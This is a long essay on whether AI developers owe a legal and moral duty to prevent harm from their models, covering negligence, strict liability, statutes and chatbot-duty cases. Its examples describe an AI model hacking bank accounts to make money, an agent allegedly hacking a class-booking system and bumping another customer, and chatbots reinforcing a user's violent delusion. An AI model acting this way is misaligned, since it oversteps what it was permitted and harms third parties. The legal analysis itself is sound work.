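# Whether AI Developers Have a Duty to Prevent the Harms Their Products Cause

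## What a duty to prevent harm is and where such duties come from

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train AI models and release them to the public, and people have begun to blame those models for their injuries. Often no statute forbade the release. Whether the company still had a duty to prevent the harm is partly a moral question and partly a legal one, and the legal part depends mostly on tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue.

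*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a company releases a powerful general-purpose model. Some months later, a user tells the model to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. The user didn't ask for that, and the company didn't predict it, though arguably it could have. If no statute barred the release or required any particular test beforehand, what did the company owe the account holders who lost their money?

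### Five sources of obligation

The account holders could look for a duty in morality, the company's own promises, tort law, statutes, and the rules on company directors. The main practical difference is who can hold the company to the duty.

Moral duties cover the widest range of conduct. Someone can think the company acted wrongly by taking a risk with other people's money that it could have reduced, without having a view on what a court would do. But courts don't enforce a duty merely because it is a moral one. If the duty were only moral, the account holders would have to rely on conscience or public pressure.

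A company can also bind itself by making a promise. Six companies that signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Such a promise covers only what the company chose to include, and whether an outsider can enforce it is a separate legal question.

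Under tort law, the company can owe a duty without having agreed to one. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Lawyers call this the duty of care, and it is the duty the account holders would most likely plead.

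Statutes tend to create narrower and more exact duties. For example, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *The AI Enforcement Seesaw*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts, it requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety protocols and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties punish developers for failing to publish or report, but do not compensate anyone the model harms.

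The company's directors also have a duty of care, but they owe it to the company, and it has little in common with the tort duty besides the name.

In practice these sources overlap. Courts often treat the violation of a statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of carelessness when the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts give similar weight to a failure to follow industry safety standards. So a practice that developers adopted voluntarily can later help a court decide what reasonable care required of all of them.

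### How judges create a duty without legislation

A company can owe a legal duty that no legislature enacted. In common law countries, including the United States, Britain and Canada, judges built most of tort law by deciding disputes one at a time and following or extending earlier decisions. The best-known American example of a judge-made duty for manufacturers is more than a century old, and the facts of the case resemble the AI industry's situation.

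Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when a wheel made of defective wood collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm and sold the car to a dealer, who sold it to MacPherson. A reasonable inspection could have revealed the defect, but Buick had not made one. MacPherson had no contract with Buick, and the company argued that it owed a duty of care only to its own customer, the dealer.

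In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Cardozo (1916), writing for New York's highest court, rejected that argument by working through older cases. The court had held a seller who mislabelled a poison liable to the customer who eventually bought it. It had later held a contractor liable to the workmen who used his badly built scaffold, and a manufacturer liable when its coffee urn exploded in a restaurant. The rule therefore no longer covered only things made to injure. Cardozo drew from these cases a rule with two conditions. The product must be reasonably certain to endanger life and limb if its maker is careless, and the maker must know that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again. Where both hold, the maker must take care regardless of its contracts, because, as Cardozo wrote of the obligation, "We have put its source in the law." He observed that Buick's position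 would have protected the dealer, the one person almost certain not to use the car.

Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented. He thought the ruling extended liability further than any case the court had yet approved, and he pointed out that none of the 80,000 wheels the maker had supplied to Buick had proved defective before this one. His complaint has some merit, because Buick had to answer for a duty whose reach the court settled only after the accident. But the common law develops through such rulings, so an AI developer can owe a duty today without any AI legislation, though nobody can say in advance exactly how far that duty goes.

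Cardozo also limited his rule to dangers that are probable, not merely possible. It concerned physical objects that cause bodily injury, so it does not obviously cover a model that drains a bank account.

Legislatures can confirm, change or displace the law judges have made. Under the general duty of ordinary care in California's Civil Code, "Everyone is responsible" for injuries they cause to others by failing to take such care, and not only for their wilful acts (Open Casebook, *Breach of Duty*). Congress can override state tort law by federal statute, which lawyers call preemption. Where it has not, each state keeps its own tort law, and the states differ on fairly basic points. For example, state courts disagree over whether the foreseeability of a harm should affect whether a duty exists at all (Steenson, 2023).

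### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the standard account of the four elements that the person suing, the plaintiff, must prove. Duty means the defendant owed the plaintiff an obligation to take care. Breach means the defendant fell short of that obligation. Causation means the injury would not have happened without the breach and was a direct enough result of it in the eyes of the law, which usually requires that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the injury. Damage means the plaintiff suffered a kind of injury that the law recognises.

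The account holders could have trouble with each element. They never dealt with the company, so it may deny owing them a duty. To show breach, they must identify some test or safeguard that a careful developer would have used. To show causation, they must trace the loss through a user's instruction and then through conduct that nobody intended. The company could also contest the loss, since courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims over purely economic losses than over physical injury or property damage.

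Strict liability removes one of these obstacles, because the plaintiff does not have to show that the defendant was careless. The familiar example is product liability, the rules that make manufacturers and sellers liable for injuries from defective products. According to the Congressional Research Service, the plaintiff in such a case generally has to prove that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused the injury. One reason courts give for the rule is that a business can usually bear or insure against the loss more easily than the injured person can. If the company in the hypothetical had run every test a careful developer would run, the negligence claim would fail, but a strict liability claim might still succeed.

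Strict liability and negligence are harder to separate in practice, because product liability law mixes strict rules with others that resemble negligence, in proportions that vary by state. Courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that releasing a very capable model could conceivably qualify, though judges are slow to add to that list. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in the Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, is more doubtful. He said that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. If he is right, most plaintiffs will have to prove that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model.

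### Developers, deployers, users and third parties

The wheel maker, Buick, the dealer and MacPherson all have rough counterparts in AI. A developer is a company that trains and releases a model. A deployer builds the model into a product or service and offers it to users, who give the system its instructions. A third party is anyone else the system affects, like the account holders in the hypothetical. A company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

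Axios reported that a man in Australia asked his AI agent, a system that can act on websites and accounts, to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer from the class. That customer is a third party and may never have used an AI product. If a business had built such an agent on an openly available model and run it on rented cloud servers, the model's maker, the cloud provider, the business and the user could each blame one of the others.

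Cardozo left open whether the maker of a component, such as the wheel, owes a duty to the product's end user, because the company that assembles the product ought to inspect the part first. The question has now come up for language models. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about an underage user and a chatbot that plays fictional characters, a federal trial court allowed product liability claims against both the chatbot's maker and Google. The plaintiff alleged that the chatbot was built on Google's language model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), the court was willing to treat Google as the manufacturer of a component part.

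### What each stage of a lawsuit establishes

The court in *Garcia* did not find that the chatbot was defective. The ruling is easy to misread that way, and so is most news about AI litigation.

A US civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff states what the defendant allegedly did and what the plaintiff wants the court to order. *Raine* is a suit against OpenAI over a teenager's death. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. A complaint shows that someone has made an accusation but is not evidence that the accusation is true.

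The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss (called a demurrer in California's state courts), commonly on the ground that the claim would fail in law even if every alleged fact were true. The judge therefore assumes the facts and decides only whether the law offers a remedy for them. The court did this in *Garcia*. It held that the chatbot counts as a product so far as the claims concern its design, such as an alleged lack of age verification, and it dismissed parts of the claim that rested on what the chatbot expressed. This was one trial court's ruling on the law, and the court made no finding about what the chatbot did to anyone. A successful motion does not clear the defendant's conduct either, since a judge may dismiss a case about real carelessness if the law gives the plaintiff no claim.

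If the case survives, it moves to discovery, in which the two sides exchange documents and witnesses answer questions under oath. An AI company may have to hand over internal test results that outsiders have never seen. Exchanging material does not make it part of the trial record, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's information service. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, which ends the case without a trial if no factual dispute requires one and the law clearly favours one side.

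At trial, a jury or a judge sitting alone weighs the evidence. The plaintiff must show that their account is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. This is far lower than the standard for a criminal conviction, which is proof beyond reasonable doubt. A verdict for the plaintiff establishes, for that case, that the defendant is responsible for the harm.

Few cases get that far. The American Bar Association's *Steps in a Trial* explains that the parties can settle at any time, even while the jury is deliberating, and that a settlement does not usually state that anyone was right or wrong. The terms often stay private. A company does not admit fault just by paying, and the payment does not show that the claim was weak. Settlements also slow the development of the law, because judges can extend or limit a duty only in cases they decide. Van der Merwe and colleagues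 observe that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service described the suits over health-related AI, including those about character chatbots, as generally in their early phases, with no findings on the merits.

### Federal law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no general federal statute requires AI developers to prevent harm. *AI Enforcement Accelerates as Federal Policy Stalls and States Step In* (2026), a survey by the law firm Morgan Lewis, called comprehensive federal legislation elusive in April. Democrats are preparing bills on testing and liability for the Congress that begins in January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The main AI-specific federal law, the Take It Down Act, deals with intimate images published without the subject's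 consent. Developers remain subject to older, more general law: state tort law, the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and every state's consumer protection statutes. President Trump has called for a national standard that would forbid conflicting state laws, but Congress has not enacted one.

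## Does the absence of a prohibition remove the obligation?

Because Congress has passed no general AI safety law, a developer can often say truthfully that no statute forbade the release of its model. It might then conclude that it had no obligation to prevent the harm that followed. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. No law prohibited the company from releasing the model.
2. A company must prevent a harm only if some law prohibits the conduct that leads to it.
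3. So the company had no obligation to prevent the harm.

The argument works only if "law" means the same thing in both premises. If it means statutes, the first premise is often true, but the second is false wherever judges enforce duties that no legislature enacted. If it also includes judge-made law, the second premise is more plausible, at least for legal obligations, but the company can't assert the first until someone has examined whether releasing the model was negligent. Under either meaning, the second premise fails as a claim about moral obligations. Few people think lying to a friend is acceptable just because it is usually legal.

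### The duty that exists without a statute

People accused of causing harm once had a fairly good defence if they had broken no specific rule. Geistfeld (2009) explains in *Social Value as a Policy-Based Limitation of the Ordinary Duty* that the early common law recognised only narrow duties, often tied to a person's status or occupation, and that its characteristic rule was immunity from liability. After that system ended in the mid-nineteenth century, courts merged the narrow duties into the general duty of care.

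The modern wording is in section 7 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm. Restatements are summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts may follow or reject them. Under section 7, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty of reasonable care. A court may make an exception for a class of cases, but only if it names the principle or policy that justifies the exception. The grounds Geistfeld lists include conflict with another area of law, administrative difficulty, and deference to a discretionary decision by another branch of government. The absence of a statute is not among them, and a legislature that has merely failed to act has made no decision for a court to defer to. Steenson notes that some states have specifically rejected the Institute's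 approach to duty, but the dispute he describes is about the role of foreseeability, not whether a duty requires a statute.

Much depends on what counts as creating a risk. Stapleton (2009) points out that the Restatement presumes a duty when conduct creates a risk of physical harm and no duty when it does not, but never defines what it means to create a risk. Abraham and Kendrick (2019), in *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty*, illustrate the conventional distinction with a driver who must take reasonable care to avoid hitting a pedestrian who steps into the street, and a bystander who sees the collision coming but has no duty to act. A developer that trains a model and sells access to it resembles the driver. It would look more like the bystander if the complaint were that it had failed to stop criminals from using another company's model.

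Scholars on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation both hold that a duty already exists. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls for urgent regulation of the most advanced models. He also writes that tort law applies to a new technology automatically, before any statute addresses it, and that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes most new technology statutes, largely because general law on fraud, injury and contract already covers the new cases. His argument against special rules for AI therefore depends on the existence of those general duties. A company that tells legislators an AI statute is unnecessary because existing law is enough can't consistently argue in court that it had no duty because there was no AI statute.

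According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, relying heavily on tort law may be premature while social norms around AI are still forming. That is a reason for judges to go slowly in deciding what care requires of a developer, but it doesn't show that a developer may be careless in the meantime. The American Law Institute is trying to help judges through its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which would derive rules for AI harms from existing tort doctrine. Its council approved the project in October 2024, and the institute was still holding meetings on a draft in June 2026. Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan both work on the project.

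The general duty has gaps where the lack of a statute can matter a great deal. Ramakrishnan imagines a negligently built sales agent that defrauds a consumer, and a model that engages an underage user in sexualised conversation and causes severe distress. He concludes that neither victim could recover from the developer under existing negligence doctrine, because a duty to avoid purely economic or emotional injury arises only in narrow circumstances. He wants courts to extend the duty to cover conduct by a model that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. Until they do, a developer in such a case has a real argument that it is not liable in negligence, though product liability or a specific statute might still apply.

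### Breaking a safety statute and obeying one

If a legislature does act and a developer obeys every rule it makes, the developer has a better argument than it would if there were no rules, because the state has considered the activity and said what it requires. Courts still don't usually accept compliance as a complete defence, although they treat a violation of the same rules as close to conclusive against the developer.

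Under section 14 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a company that violates a statute without excuse is negligent if the legislature designed the statute to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect people like the victim. Lawyers call this negligence per se. The plaintiff doesn't have to persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have behaved differently.

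Suppose a statute requires developers to test whether their models can break into hospital computers. If a developer skips the test, its model disables a hospital's systems, and a patient is injured, the violation establishes negligence, though the patient would still have to prove that the violation caused the injury. If the same model had instead recommended a dangerous dose of medicine to a user, the skipped test would not establish negligence under section 14, because the legislature wrote the statute to prevent a different kind of accident. Section 15 excuses some violations, such as when a company took reasonable care in trying to comply, when the government presented the requirement in a confusing way, or when complying would have been more dangerous than violating the statute.

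The rule that obeying a statute doesn't rule out negligence goes back to *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892). A railway had taken the precautions that a statute required at a crossing, and the US Supreme Court held that this was not a complete defence to a negligence claim. The Court reasoned that legislators can't determine in advance what ordinary care will demand at every crossing, so each case "must stand upon its own merits". *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (Geistfeld, 2014) traces the modern rule to later courts that followed this decision. Under Section 16 of the Restatement, which keeps the rule, obeying a statute is evidence of care, but a jury may still find the company negligent for failing to do more. Section 4 of the Institute's separate Restatement on product liability has the same pair of rules. A product that violates a safety statute is defective with respect to the risks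 the statute addresses, but one that complies may still be defective. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect the same approach for AI, with compliance necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability unless a legislature has said otherwise.

The two rules can look inconsistent, as though courts respected the legislature only when that hurt the defendant. Geistfeld thinks a single principle explains both, and he shows it with the usual test of reasonable care. A company should take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the harm it would be expected to prevent, which is the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

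B < PL

For example, a regulator might consider only the risk of fraud, estimate the expected losses at $10 million, and order a safeguard that costs $6 million. A developer that refuses fails the test, and counting other risks would only strengthen the case against it. But the model may also create $15 million in expected losses from hacking. A better safeguard that costs $18 million and prevents both kinds of loss is then worth buying, because it prevents $25 million in losses. Even a developer that already has the cheaper safeguard would spend another $12 million to prevent $15 million in losses. A court can therefore require the better safeguard without disputing anything the regulator decided about fraud.

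### When permission does protect

By the same reasoning, compliance should be a complete defence if the company can prove that regulators weighed all the relevant risks and rejected the precaution the plaintiff now says it should have taken. In Geistfeld's account, the company can lose this defence if a new precaution has since become available, an old one has become cheaper, or new risks have come to light. Under the product liability Restatement, a court may similarly treat compliance as conclusive when the standard is recent, addresses the exact issue in the case, and came out of a thorough process informed by real expertise.

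An AI developer would struggle to meet those conditions. A statute that requires developers to publish protocols and report incidents doesn't specify which safeguards are good enough, and both the technology and its costs change within months. Courts presume that even the Food and Drug Administration's rules are only minimum requirements. Geistfeld defends this presumption because the agency can't thoroughly examine every aspect of every product it regulates. If the presumption is right for prescription drugs, it should apply more strongly to general-purpose AI models, which have no comparable federal approval process.

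A 1991 American Law Institute study argued against this presumption and for a broader defence, because regulators have specialised knowledge and see a product's overall effects, while a jury sees one injury. The study also warned that liability would discourage useful activities.

Legislatures can protect companies by statute. Colorado presumes that a product is not defective if it complied with a federal or state safety rule, though the plaintiff may rebut the presumption, and a federal statute may preempt state claims altogether. By contrast, Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance* reports that Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in late 2023 that evidence of compliance is inadmissible in product liability cases, a rule only a minority of states follow. Companies are also protected when the law forbids a precaution, because under section 16 it isn't negligent to leave out a safeguard that would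 have been illegal. But each of these protections depends on a rule that the company followed or a decision that a public body made, so a developer that can point only to an absence of rules can't claim any of them.

### Leaving the limits to governments

Executives have better arguments for treating the law as the limit of their moral obligations than the claim that lawful conduct can't be wrong, and few rely on that claim alone.

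One of these is the democratic argument that deciding which risks a society should run is a political choice, and that elected governments, unlike chief executives, answer to the people who bear those risks. AI executives have said similar things. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical". Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". Neither man was claiming that companies owe nothing until governments act, and both companies publish their own safety policies.

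The democratic argument is weaker than it first appears, because a company that adds a safeguard to its own product isn't governing anybody, while a company that releases a risky model endangers people who had no say in the decision. Legislatures have also left the general duty of care in place. California's legislature stated in the findings of its 2025 frontier AI act, which Ramakrishnan quotes, that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

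Regulation also arrives late. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that regulators may not keep pace with AI and will probably know less about it than the companies do. Dickinson likewise says that regulators have to guess where a technology is going and then struggle to update their rules, though he takes this as a reason to have fewer rules. So for some time after a new danger appears, the developer may be the only party that both knows about it and can act on it.

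Companies also help decide whether rules exist at all. Dickinson expects the largest technology firms to shape the rules that legislators write to constrain them. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, arguing that the federal government, not the states, should regulate the most capable models. A company can oppose a bill in good faith, and preferring a federal law is coherent. But a company that helps defeat a rule is badly placed to present the rule's absence as the public's considered permission. Courts also don't need to wait for legislation before they allow negligence claims against AI developers, as an article in Lawfare noted while tech leaders were fighting the California bill.

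In June 2011, the governments on the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under Principle 11, companies should avoid infringing people's human rights and should address the harms in which they are involved. According to the official commentary, this responsibility "exists independently of States' abilities and/or willingness" to meet their own obligations, and it goes beyond compliance with national law. A company should therefore look for the harms it might cause, act on what it finds, check whether its response worked, and explain what it did. The principles create no new legal obligations, and because they concern only human rights, they don't cover every loss a product might cause. But they are hard to reconcile with the view that a company may do whatever its government has not yet forbidden.

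The democratic defence holds where citizens reasonably disagree about values, for example over how a chatbot should discuss abortion or religion, because companies have no special authority to settle such questions for everyone. The defence is weak when a model breaks into bank accounts, because legislatures have already made it a crime for a person to do that.

### Profit within the rules

*A Friedman doctrine*, by the economist Milton Friedman (1970), is the best-known defence of managers who do no more than the rules require. Friedman argues that a manager works for the company's owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible. If he spends the company's money on a social goal, he is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or employees and deciding how to use the proceeds, although nobody elected him to do either. He probably won't do it well, since being good at making or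 selling a product doesn't teach him how to stop inflation, for example. Friedman replies to those who think some problems are too urgent to wait for politics that they want to achieve undemocratically what they have failed to persuade their fellow citizens to support.

Friedman held that managers should seek profit while conforming to the basic rules of society, both those in law and those "embodied in ethical custom." People often leave out this qualification. Boise State University's *Duties and Stakeholder Theory*, a teaching text, concludes that much of the dispute between Friedman and his critics therefore depends on what ethics requires.

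Friedman doesn't clearly support voluntary safeguards, though. He says ethical custom rules out deception and fraud but doesn't explain what else it covers. He also calls it improper "social responsibility" to spend more on pollution control than the law requires or the company's interests justify. He objected to this spending even though pollution injures other people, so he might well have objected to an AI safeguard that the law didn't require and that didn't pay for itself.

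Friedman's own premises still give AI developers less freedom than that example suggests. The law he tells managers to obey includes negligence law, so they must already take any precaution that reasonable care requires. He also defends the market because, ideally, all cooperation in it is voluntary and people who wouldn't benefit can stay out. If a stranger's AI agent empties someone's bank account, the victim never had that choice. When a developer saves money by omitting a safeguard and others bear the losses, it is spending other people's money, which is what he accused socially minded managers of doing. His argument remains a serious objection to using shareholders' money for causes unconnected with the company's products, but it does much less to excuse injuries that the products cause.

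### The less careful rival

A company that holds back may lose customers to a competitor that takes less care. Friedman warned that customers and employees can desert a scrupulous firm. Anthropic uses a version of this argument to justify building powerful AI at all, calling the decision "a calculated bet" that, if the technology is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. The argument is strongest when it is about the victims rather than the company's revenue. If a rival will sell an equally capable model with fewer safeguards, withdrawing the safer one protects nobody and may leave more people injured.

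Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. On the next raid, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say he harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover argued that each bandit's small share of the total harm should count. He thought the excuse was stronger when someone else really would do the same thing, but that people who use it tend to overlook side effects, such as the example they set.

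Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), described two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit found it absurd to conclude that neither had acted wrongly. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference on its own. The same could be true of two developers that both leave out a safeguard, each because it expects the other to leave it out too.

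The side effects are probably important in AI, where a few companies watch one another closely. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that one company's irresponsible practices could weaken the others' incentives to take care. If so, a company that excuses its carelessness by pointing to a careless rival is helping to make that rival careless. The prediction about the rival may also be wrong. A competitor's equivalent model might arrive months later, which would give potential victims time to prepare, and customers may not leave over a safeguard they never notice.

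This defence can justify staying in the market with a safer product than the rival's, but not copying the rival's carelessness, because then the victims gain nothing from the company's presence. At most, it might excuse dropping a safeguard so burdensome that customers would otherwise leave for a less safe product, and the company would need evidence that they would leave.

### The people harmed by delay

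Withholding a model harms people too. The model might have helped a doctor recognise a rare disease, or a programmer fix a security flaw before criminals found it. Nobody will identify most of the people who lose out, and they have no one to sue. Ramakrishnan takes this seriously as an objection to strict liability. Many of a model's benefits go to people who never pay the developer, so a developer that must pay for all the harm may withhold tools that would do more good than harm.

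The usual reply is that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver who is hurrying to save five people and finds someone trapped on the road ahead. He may not run that person over, even if stopping means that the five die. Tort law similarly requires drivers to take care not to injure people but usually doesn't require bystanders to rescue them. By this reasoning, a developer can't justify injuring one group of people by pointing to another group that it helped.

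I find the reply less convincing for small risks than for certain deaths.

 

Most people accept that ambulances speeding through towns put pedestrians in some danger, because the risk to each pedestrian is slight and anyone might need an ambulance one day. A developer could defend releasing a model with wide benefits and slight risks on the same grounds. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their overall results, would go further and give the distinction between harming and failing to help no weight of its own. For them, the case for early release depends on how long a precaution takes and how much harm it prevents. They may therefore favour caution over speed, particularly if the precaution guards against a catastrophe.

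This defence holds up best of the four, but it can only affect how much care is reasonable and doesn't exempt a developer from taking care. The burden of a precaution, the B in the negligence test, can include the benefits that people lose while the company carries it out. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter rules partly because it can take account of such benefits. A developer that relies on them has to show that they justify leaving out the particular precaution it omitted. The benefit to patients of an early release might justify skipping a further year of testing, but it wouldn't justify omitting a safeguard that engineers could have added in an afternoon.

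## To whom a developer owes care

A plaintiff who says a developer was careless must show that the developer owed care to her in particular. A judge decides whether it did, often on a motion to dismiss. This duty is easiest to show for users of a chatbot, harder for strangers whom a user injures, and usually hardest for people who lost only money.

### Creating a risk and failing to prevent one

Suppose a man tells a chatbot for weeks that his neighbour is spying on him, the chatbot agrees, and he attacks the neighbour. The neighbour can complain that the chatbot reinforced the delusion, which falls under the general duty of care. The neighbour can also complain that the company saw alarming conversations and warned nobody, which puts it in the position of a bystander who fails to help.

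California's Supreme Court distinguished between creating a danger and failing to control other people in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station had offered cash to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another motorist off the road, and the motorist died. The station argued that it had no duty to control its listeners. The court replied that the motorist's family was complaining about the contest itself, which had created the danger, and that it was foreseeable that young listeners would speed to win. A chatbot that encourages a user to do something dangerous resembles the contest much more closely than one that gives a dry answer to a factual question.

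The same court set out two steps for the second kind of complaint in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), a suit by athletes whose coach had sexually abused them as teenagers. The plaintiff must first show a special relationship, or some other recognised reason why the defendant had to protect her. If she does, the court considers whether policy reasons should limit the duty. The athletes' claim went ahead against the sport's national federation, which could discipline and ban coaches, but not against the US Olympic Committee.

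### How much the company must foresee

A judge can treat foreseeability as a general question, asking whether chatbots sometimes encourage dangerous people, or as a specific one, asking whether the company could have known that a particular man would attack a particular neighbour. Defendants prefer the specific question.

To decide whether a duty exists, California courts ask whether the defendant's general kind of conduct tends to cause the kind of harm that occurred. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a Ralphs lorry driver had stopped beside a freeway for a snack, and a motorist died after hitting his trailer. The court held that Ralphs owed a duty because stopping beside a freeway is the kind of conduct that leads to collisions. Whether this driver had acted reasonably was for the jury. Florida's Supreme Court took a similar view in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992). A duty exists there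 if the defendant's conduct created a general "zone of risk", and the court considers the foreseeability of the particular injury later, when it decides causation.

A duty to warn is different, because the company must know what to warn about and whom to warn. It can train its model not to encourage violence without knowing which users are dangerous, but it can't report a user it has no reason to suspect.

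### The Rowland factors applied to a chatbot

To decide whether to make an exception to the general duty, California judges use a checklist from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), in which a guest injured his hand on a cracked tap handle that his host knew about. They apply the checklist to a whole category of cases. For the man and his neighbour, that category might be lawsuits against companies whose chatbots reinforce users' violent delusions.

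1. Foreseeability of the harm. This favours a duty. Companies that screen conversations for violence evidently expect some users to be violent.
2. Certainty that the plaintiff was injured. An assault leaves little doubt, so this also favours a duty.
3. Closeness of the connection between the conduct and the injury. This is probably the company's best factor, because the user made his own decision to attack. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using Apple's video-calling app had crashed into a family's car and killed a child. A California appeal court held that Apple owed the family no duty to lock the app for drivers, partly because the connection was too remote. A chatbot that discussed the victim with the attacker is closer to the injury than that.
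4. Moral blame. There is much more of it if employees knew about the danger and left the product alone.
5. The policy of preventing future harm. A duty would give companies a reason to train their models not to agree with paranoid users.
6. The burden on the defendant and the consequences for the community. Changing how a model responds protects everyone at once. Having staff read every conversation would be expensive, and most users would hate it.
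7. The availability, cost and prevalence of insurance. This one is hard to call, since insurers have few past AI claims from which to set a price.

The list gives a court little reason to excuse companies from taking care over what their chatbots say, but better reasons for not requiring them to watch every user.

### Users, children and people in crisis

A company that offers a chatbot to the public deals directly with its users and can foresee that a dangerous answer may hurt them. Companies still dispute that they owe these users a duty of care. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that the complaint alleged no recognised legal duty. The court let most of the case proceed, and it settled in January 2026. After *MacPherson*, a developer whose model reaches users through another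 company's product can't avoid a duty of care just because it has no contract with them.

Reasonable care towards children requires allowing for how children behave. A company that knows, or should know, that a user is a minor therefore has to expect that user to be more trusting than an adult and to have poorer judgment.

In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who died by suicide sued the church whose pastors had counselled him. California's Supreme Court held that the pastors, who were not therapists, had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. It worried that such a duty would discourage people from offering counselling. An AI company could cite *Nally* against a claim that its chatbot should have found the user professional help. The case is less useful against a claim, like the one in *Raine*, that the chatbot made the user's condition worse.

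### Strangers hurt by a user

The law doesn't normally require anyone to control another person. People who commit violence are responsible for it, and a rule that made everyone answerable for everyone else would require extensive surveillance. The exceptions depend on special relationships, such as those between parents and young children or jailers and prisoners. In 1976 California's Supreme Court added the relationship between therapists and their patients.

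In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a patient at the university's hospital in Berkeley told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain the patient. They did, but released him after deciding that he was rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and the patient killed her two months later. The court held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, that may mean warning the victim or calling the police.

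The same court limited the duty four years later in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*. The county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day of his release. The court found that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim.

### Therapist, gun seller or telephone company

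A developer that can read conversations, flag them and suspend accounts resembles a therapist in some ways. People tell chatbots things they would tell almost nobody else. But a therapist knows who the patient is, has training in assessing danger and sees a limited number of people. A chatbot company may know little more about a user than an email address, and it relies mostly on software to read conversations.

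The power to suspend an account also gives a developer less control than the taekwondo federation had. The federation could cut off a coach's access to athletes by banning him. Banning a chatbot user takes away one source of information or encouragement but does not otherwise restrict what he does.

The gun seller is a better comparison when the complaint is about what the company supplied. Under the doctrine of negligent entrustment, someone who gives a dangerous thing to a person he knows, or has reason to know, is unfit to have it can be liable to anyone hurt as a result. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court held that a shop that sells a gun to a customer it knows is drunk may be liable to the person he shoots. A chatbot isn't a weapon and has many harmless uses, and a court may doubt that access to an online service is a "thing" at all. For the doctrine to apply, the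 company must also have had reason to distrust the particular customer.

Telephone companies carry threats and criminal plans, and nobody expects them to warn the victims. They don't listen to the calls or compose either side of them. A chatbot developer's product composes half of the conversation, so the telephone company is the weakest of the three comparisons for a hosted service such as ChatGPT. The comparison fits better when a developer has published a model's weights and other people run it on their own computers. That developer can't read or flag conversations or suspend users, so a duty to warn would make no sense, though it may still owe care in how it trained the model.

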